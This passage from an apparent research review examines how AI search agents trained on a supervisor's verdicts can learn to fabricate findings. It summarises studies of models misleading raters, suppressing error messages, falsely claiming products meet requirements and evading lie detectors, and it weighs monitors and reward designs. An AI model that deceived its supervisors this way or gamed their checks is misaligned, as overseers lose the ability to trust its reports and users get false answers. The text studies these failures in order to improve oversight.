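Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. Most of the models already knew the answers, which left little room for improvement. In another test, Carro and colleagues told the models to start from a general belief about the topic, which was false in half the cases. Debate then significantly improved GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% when its starting belief was false. Some weaker models can therefore correct themselves through debate, but a developer can't assume that a given model will.

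Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. This would explain why their model judges gained less than those in the hidden-passage experiments, where the judges couldn't know the story in advance. It also means their results are not direct evidence against using an opponent to find evidence for a supervisor. They do suggest that the supervisor may not change its mind once the evidence is found, since a model with a firm but mistaken belief about a company's founding year may keep it after a good counterargument.

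Elasky and colleagues studied how a judge uses criticism. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model, which could see the whole problem, judged whether the solution was correct. In three of the five combinations of models they tried, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. The judge improved mostly by accepting fewer wrong solutions. In the other two combinations, the critic made no difference.

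The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treated its objections as claims to check. In the two unsuccessful combinations, the critic was no better than the judge. These judges also verified much less for themselves when a critic took part, and tended to summarise its objections as testimony. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that, with only five combinations, this explanation is a plausible hypothesis at best. Still, a developer can test both conditions before using a critic. Removing the later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single critique, which uses much less compute than a full debate, may be enough.

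### Proofs that need only a few queries

Computer scientists have studied an idealised version of this problem, in which a verifier can read only a few places of a long input but can question somebody who has read all of it. These methods are called interactive proofs of proximity. *Distribution-Free Proofs of Proximity* (2023) defines them with a prover P, whom the verifier V has no reason to trust. P knows the whole input X, which has n symbols, while V can ask for the symbol at any position it chooses. For a property such as "every entry in this table has a matching receipt" and a chosen tolerance ε, the proof has to meet two conditions:

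- If X has the property, an honest prover can get V to accept it with high probability.
- If X differs from every input with the property in more than a share ε of its symbols, V rejects it with high probability, whatever the prover does.

A prover can save the verifier work. For example, suppose the prover claims that a string of a million letters is two palindromes in a row, like "levelnoon". Without help, the verifier doesn't know where the first palindrome ends, so it can't tell which letters should match. The prover gives that position. The verifier then picks a letter at random and compares it with its mirror image in the same palindrome.

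Suppose more than 5% of the string's letters would have to change to make it valid. Changing one letter repairs one mismatched pair, so more than 10% of the letters must differ from their mirror images, whichever position the prover names. Each comparison then finds a mismatch with probability above 0.1, and 29 comparisons find at least one with probability above 95% (1 − 0.9²⁹). The verifier reads at most 58 of the million letters, and a dishonest prover cannot prevent detection at this rate by naming the wrong position.

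*A Structural Theorem for Local Algorithms* (2020) describes an earlier result that, for some properties, a verifier with such a proof needs far fewer queries than a verifier without one. Like the prover's message in the example, an agent's locator shows the supervisor where to look, and if it is wrong, the supervisor finds out by looking.

In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026), the verifier must resist even a cheating prover with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the input. This guarantee is much stronger than any from the debate experiments, where a more persuasive consultant made the judges less accurate. The paper also counts the honest prover's queries separately from the verifier's, because a proof is more useful if the honest prover doesn't have to read everything either. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI safety, uses these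 proofs in its own proof systems. In that paper, the verifier can make all its queries to the input at the end of the exchange. A supervisor could similarly read the agent's whole account before deciding which log entries to open.

The guarantee requires the verifier to have direct access to the input and to receive the true symbol each time. These conditions may not hold for a search agent. A supervisor that sees only the reasoning lacks that access, and an agent that can edit the log can change the answers the verifier receives.

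The tolerance is also a problem. *A Structural Theorem for Local Algorithms* explains that a verifier that can't read the whole input can be sure only that it is close to a correct one. If the input is a list of 40 claims and the tolerance ε is 5%, one fabricated claim is only 2.5% of the list, so the verifier may accept the list. That claim could be the whole answer for a user who asked when the company was founded.

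The property also needs an exact definition. A program can check whether a quotation appears at a given place in the log, so a proof of this kind could in principle cover a very large collection of quotations. But it takes judgement to decide whether a passage supports a claim, or whether a page the agent left out should have changed its answer.

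## What agents learn when the supervisor's verdict is their reward

In the experiments on judges, the supervisor assessed finished runs, and its verdict had no effect on the agent. Developers also use such verdicts as rewards in training. The training algorithm has the agent attempt each question several times, scores the attempts using the supervisor's verdicts, and makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring ones. If the supervisor cannot tell an invented finding from a real one, both get the same score. Training therefore pushes the agent towards reasoning that looks grounded to the supervisor, whether or not it is.

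A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), shows how this happens. It gives attempt i, with reward rᵢ, the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Training makes behaviour with a positive advantage more likely and behaviour with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the agent makes four attempts at the bridge question. In two it writes "the page says it was founded in 1923", once after reading the company's page and once after an empty search. In the other two it admits that it found nothing. A reasoning-only supervisor gives each report 1 and each admission 0.2, so the reports get an advantage of +1 and the admissions −1. Training then reinforces the invented report as strongly as the real one. If the supervisor could read the log and gave the invented report 0, that report's advantage would be −0.91.

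### Feedback from evaluators who see only part of the situation

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem mathematically for training on human feedback. One of its examples is ChatGPT, whose users rate answers without seeing the web content it read. In the paper's model, each run has a true value, G, but the evaluator sees only part of the run. The evaluator forms a belief about the rest and rates the run at G_obs, its expected value under that belief. With unlimited feedback, standard training favours the agent whose runs look best to the evaluator, as measured by average G_obs.

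An evaluator can overrate or underrate a run, and the sizes of these errors are

E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G) and E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs).

Lang and colleagues compare the agent that looks best to the supervisor with the agent that is truly best. Compared with the truly best agent, the best-looking agent shows deceptive inflation if, on average, the supervisor overestimates its value by more (higher E⁺) and its apparent value is higher (higher G_obs). It shows overjustification if, on average, the supervisor underestimates its value by less (lower E⁻) and its true value is lower (lower G), meaning that it sacrifices real value to avoid being underrated.

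In the first example, an agent installs software and the evaluator reads a log. The agent can suppress error messages, and it learns to do so if the evaluator is not suspicious enough of a log without them. In the second, a successful installation leaves no message, and a sceptical evaluator suspects that the agent skipped it. The agent therefore learns to print a long log, even though the evaluator would prefer not to read one.

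Both failures can occur in the bridge example. Suppose a supported answer is worth 1, an invented one −1, and an admission 0.2. A supervisor that is 90% sure the page exists values the report at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. An invented report then looks better than an honest admission, which is deceptive inflation, and E⁺ is 1.8. A supervisor that is only 50% sure values the report at 0, even in the twin run, where it is worth 1. The agent could remove the doubt by collecting more evidence that the supervisor can verify. If the extra work reduces the run's true value to 0.7, the run looks better than before but is worth less, which is overjustification.

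Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two failures must occur when the best-looking agent is not truly best and the truly best agent does not look best. They assume that the same run always gives the evaluator the same view, and they do not establish how severe the failure will be. Their model also leaves out the possibility that the agent itself tells the evaluator what happened, which matters for a supervisor that sees only the agent's reasoning.

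They also tried giving the training algorithm an exact model of what the evaluator could see and believed. In three of four small simulated cases, the agent then learned the best behaviour, which standard training had failed to produce. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation looked the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages, so the feedback gave only an average value for the two possibilities. A reasoning-only supervisor's ratings of the bridge pair have the same limitation.

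### Tests with language models

Two later experiments found similar effects in language models. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a model to answer questions about long passages, using a reward model that imitated human judgements. People then had three minutes to decide whether its answers were right. Training increased their approval by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points, depending on the reward model, but barely improved the answers. With one reward model, people accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0% before training. The model had learned to select or invent favourable evidence.

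These people had the passage but too little time to read it thoroughly. An agent can therefore learn to exploit a supervisor that has the log but doesn't read it thoroughly. For programming tasks, the proxy reward was whether a program passed the two simplest tests, and the model learned to write faulty programs that passed its evaluators' tests.

In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot advised simulated customers on products whose specifications only it could see, so the customers judged its advice without access to the evidence. When the reward was their immediate satisfaction, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of their purchases fell below zero. In one conversation, the chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions met the customer's requirement for 8K resolution.

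Liang and colleagues then had customers give feedback only after a simulation had shown them how their purchase turned out. The real value rose throughout training and became positive, and the chatbot in the television example now said that no option had 8K resolution. Unlike Lang and colleagues, they attribute the original problem mainly to the chatbot's influence on customers' expectations. But their remedy resembles a delayed evidence check, because customers see a result that the chatbot's wording cannot change.

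### When fabrication pays

A simple calculation, with numbers chosen for illustration, shows how often a supervisor would have to detect fabrications. Suppose the agent's search returned nothing. A reported finding earns 1 if the supervisor accepts it, admitting the empty search earns 0.2, and a detected fabrication costs c. If the supervisor detects fabrications with probability p, a fabrication earns on average

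(1 − p) × 1 − p × c = 1 − p(1 + c).

Fabrication is rewarded more than admission while this is greater than 0.2, so p must reach 0.8/(1 + c) to remove the incentive to fabricate. The table also shows the threshold for other admission rewards.

| Cost of a detected fabrication | Admission earns 0 | Admission earns 0.2 | Admission earns 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 25% |
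| 3 | 25% | 20% | 12.5% |

The top left cell is close to how developers usually train search agents. As *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes, an agent can reply "not enough information", but the standard reward is 1 for a match with the stored answer and 0 otherwise. When the stored answer is a fact, an agent that admits its search found nothing gets 0, so guessing can only raise its expected reward. Rewarding such admissions reduces guessing but also weakens the incentive to search, because finding the answer then adds less reward.

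A developer can also change the tool to report when it has found nothing reliable. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) studies whether agents that receive such a message, without further training, abstain, search again or answer anyway. The message would at least help a supervisor with the log recognise that a search had found nothing reliable.

Larger penalties also reduce the reward for grounded reports, because a supervisor flags some of those too. If it flags them with probability q, a grounded report earns 1 − q(1 + c). At c = 15, a detection rate of 5% would be enough to deter fabrication. But if the supervisor also wrongly flagged 5% of grounded reports, a grounded report would earn only 0.2, the same as an admission. A penalty can deter fabrication and keep grounded reports worth making only if p is greater than q, which requires the supervisor's paired discrimination to be above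 zero. For a reasoning-only supervisor judging the bridge pair, p and q are equal, so no penalty can do both.

Training can remove a weak signal that the supervisor relies on. In the earlier example, agents write "it appears that" in 30% of unsupported reports and 20% of grounded ones. If the supervisor flagged this phrase and set c to 2, a grounded report would earn more on average than a fabrication (0.4 versus 0.1), but training would also teach the agent to drop the phrase. The supervisor would then flag nothing, and every fabrication would earn 1. A detection rate measured before training can therefore be much higher than the rate after training. An evidence check is harder to evade because rewording a claim doesn't change the log.

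Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested a closely related incentive. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on questions whose answers were in its instructions, such as whether an app had recently recommended unsuitable content to children. A detector used the model's internal activity to flag suspected lies for a simulated careful reviewer. The reward was 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. If the detector catches a fraction p of lies, the average reward for lying is 2 − 3p, so lying should be less rewarding than telling the truth once the detector catches more than a third of lies.

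The model trained with GRPO lied in most of its answers when the detector caught less than about 70% of the lies in the original data. This is probably because the model tried many responses and learned which kinds the detector missed, rather than lying at random. In one setting, all its responses began with the same cautious phrase about "initial reports". When the detector caught 95% of lies, the model lied in only 8% of its answers.

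The training method also mattered. When the model learned from fixed pairs of responses instead of its own attempts, it lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. Keeping it close to an honest starting model helped too. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detection rate above 90% and a second monitor not used in training. Their labels were simulated and the task involved no searching, so these thresholds may not apply to search agents. The experiment still shows that the simple calculation can greatly underestimate the detection rate needed.

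### Rewards that read different parts of the run

Researchers have tried several rewards for search agents and related systems, and the behavior each reward can discourage depends largely on what its scorer reads. The table assumes that both bridge runs give the stored answer, 1923.

| Reward | What the scorer reads | Does the faulty bridge run earn less than its twin? |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | The answer and the stored answer | No |
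| Agent's own ratings | The answer, and the agent's rating of each search | No |
| Judged contributions | The answer, and the reasoning and documents in each round | No |
| Internal critic | The answer and the model's internal activity | Possibly |
| Audited steps | The whole interaction history | Yes, unless the reward has reached its cap |
| Faithful reasoning | The answer, the thoughts and the retrieved text | Yes, if the judge notices the empty result |

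When only the final answer is rewarded, each search earns 0 and the answer earns its score against the stored answer. *Supervising the search process produces reliable and generalizable information-seeking agents* shows that this can be a misleading way to judge individual steps. Its framework, RAG-Gym, trains a critic that picks the agent's next step from several candidates. One version of the critic learned to value a step by how often runs continuing from it reached the right answer. Agents with this critic scored 49.6% F1 on 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of multi-step questions. F1 here measures word overlap with the stored answer.

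A critic trained on final answers alone did better, at 55.6%, and one trained on GPT-4o's rankings of individual steps reached 57.9%. The paper attributes the low score to false positives. An agent can search for something irrelevant and still answer correctly from memory, so the critic learns to score the irrelevant search highly. Accuracy can also fall when a critic chooses among more candidates. On medical questions, it dropped from 72.8% with 15 candidates per step to 71.2% with 20, possibly because the larger pool more often contained a bad step that the critic overrated.

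Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluate-as-Action*, have the agent rate its own search results from 0 to 10 after every search. The software that receives the rating never looks at the documents. The run earns the F1 score of its answer if it follows the required format, and otherwise 0. The ratings determine how training distributes the run's advantage A over its steps:

Aₖ = A × max(1 + λₖz̃ₖ, δ), with λₖ = 0.1 + 0.4 × zₖ/10,

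where zₖ is the rating of step k, z̃ₖ is the same rating standardised within the run, and δ is a tiny positive number. If the agent rates two searches 8 and 2, the first gets 1.42 times the advantage and the second 0.82 times.

The agent gains nothing by giving every search a 10, since the standardised ratings are then all zero. But nothing penalises a false rating, so an agent that invents a finding can also rate its empty search highly. The method raised average accuracy on seven question sets to 44.0% with a 3-billion-parameter model and 47.1% with a 7-billion-parameter one, compared with 40.5% and 45.5% for the best alternatives. These figures measure exact matches with stored answers, so they don't show whether the agents' reports became more faithful.

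A judge can read the documents and still have little influence on fabrication if the reward uses its verdict only to redistribute credit. In *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Wang, Xi and colleagues, 2026), a judge gives each search round two marks of 0 or 1, uₜ for finding new relevant evidence and vₜ for correct reasoning. In successful runs with n search rounds, round t gets the advantage

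Aₜ = A × n × exp(αuₜvₜ) / Σₛ exp(αuₛvₛ),

where α controls how strongly the useful rounds stand out. Rounds in failed runs all get the same advantage.

Wang and colleagues found that the judge agreed with human labels 95% of the time on a sample of 97 rounds. Accuracy rose from 29.9% to 31.4% with an 8-billion-parameter model and from 21.0% to 22.3% with a smaller one. However, the formula leaves the average advantage unchanged. If a run contains no useful round but ends in a lucky correct answer, every round and the answer still get the full advantage.

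Jia and colleagues instead subtract a penalty based on the model's internal signals. Their reward is

R = αR_task − λH,

where R_task is the answer's F1 score, H is the risk score from their critic of attention heads, and α and λ are weights. They keep the critic fixed during training. On Qwen3-8B, average exact matches rose by 0.95 percentage points and F1 by 1.29 over MMOA-RAG, the strongest comparable system. They also measured faithfulness, as the share of answers with claims that the supplied evidence did not support. This fell by 10.74, 5.62 and 3.34 points on three different models.

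A critic trained to recognise truth can apparently also improve grounding, at least when the evidence is supplied in advance. Longer training could still teach a model to evade the critic, as happened with Cundy and Gleave's weaker detectors. Internal signals also don't always transfer. Wen and colleagues tested a method that had detected a deliberately planted fault in another model with an AUROC of 99.3%, but it did no better than chance on the misleading answers that their own training had produced.

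*PrimeSeeker* uses the interaction history more directly. When its developers construct a question, they also record the facts that a successful search should establish. An auditor credits a fact only if the history contains evidence for it. Search queries, unsupported claims and the final answer don't count. The agent's reasoning counts only if it accurately reports something retrieved earlier. The reward is

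R = R_out + min(α·n_chain + β·n_answer, C),

where R_out scores the answer, n_chain counts the intermediate facts and n_answer the facts that directly support the answer. The second count earns credit only if the answer is correct, and C caps the total for facts.

Agents trained with this reward scored higher than agents trained on the answer alone on four of five search benchmarks, but lower on BrowseComp-ZH, a set of Chinese questions. Both versions started from the same model and used the same training questions, so the comparison isolates the reward's effect fairly well. However, the benchmarks score answers, not how faithfully the agent reports its findings.

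The formula also leaves an incentive to guess. If R_out is 1 for a correct answer and the cap doesn't apply, the twin earns 1 + α + β. The faulty run earns 1 + α, since its first search established the builder's name. An agent that admits its second search was empty earns α. The auditor therefore gives a higher reward for finding the page than for inventing it, but an invented answer with any chance of being right still earns more on average than an admission.

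VERITAS, a system by Zhou and colleagues, rewards faithfulness directly. It adds rewards for three relations to the reward for the answer: a search query should follow from the thought before it, a thought should properly use the text just retrieved, and the answer should follow from the last thought. A reasoning-only supervisor could judge the first and third relations, but the faulty bridge run satisfies both. The run violates the second, which the supervisor can't judge without the retrieved text.

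Before this training, Search-R1 satisfied the second relation 56.4% of the time on HotpotQA. VERITAS improved this relation by about 14% and the third by about 7.7% over Search-R1, and accuracy also rose. These gains would be more convincing if they were measured independently of the reward, because an agent can learn to exploit the errors of whichever checker is used in training. On Search-R1's HotpotQA runs, a reward model and the judge used for evaluation disagreed about the second relation in roughly 15% of cases.

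### When the answer can be checked

Rewarding the answer may seem sufficient if a program can compare it with a correct one. Unlike a judge, the program cannot be swayed by confident wording, and an invented founding year will usually be wrong. Poor searching also tends to reduce the agent's reward. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) found that runs with no searches, or with repeated or malformed queries, retrieved less of the relevant evidence and ended in fewer correct answers, although hard questions may explain part of this.

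This argument is strongest when the agent cannot already know the answer and is unlikely to guess it. *PrimeSeeker* removed questions that a strong model could answer without tools, which leaves fewer chances to earn the reward from memory. In one of Bronder's experiments, where few answers were possible, about half of the unsupported claims were right by luck, and rewarding correct answers would have reinforced them.

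Agents trained on answers can also do worse on unfamiliar questions. In the RAG-Gym experiments, they did well on the kind of question they had trained on but lost accuracy on others. They often retrieved little of the relevant evidence, which suggests they were relying on memory. An agent trained on individual search steps generalised better, but it also had a different design and a critic to choose its steps, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

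Agents with similar answer scores can also differ greatly in how they use their sources. Zhou and colleagues tested two versions of Search-R1 that correctly answered 48.0% and 48.8% of the questions in one set. The first made proper use of the retrieved text in 68.5% of the thoughts they judged, and the second in only 24.1%. In some of its failures, the second version may have ignored the text rather than invented a finding. A reward based on the answer alone would be almost the same for both versions, but a user who has no stored answer and relies on the agent's account of its sources would be much better off with the first.
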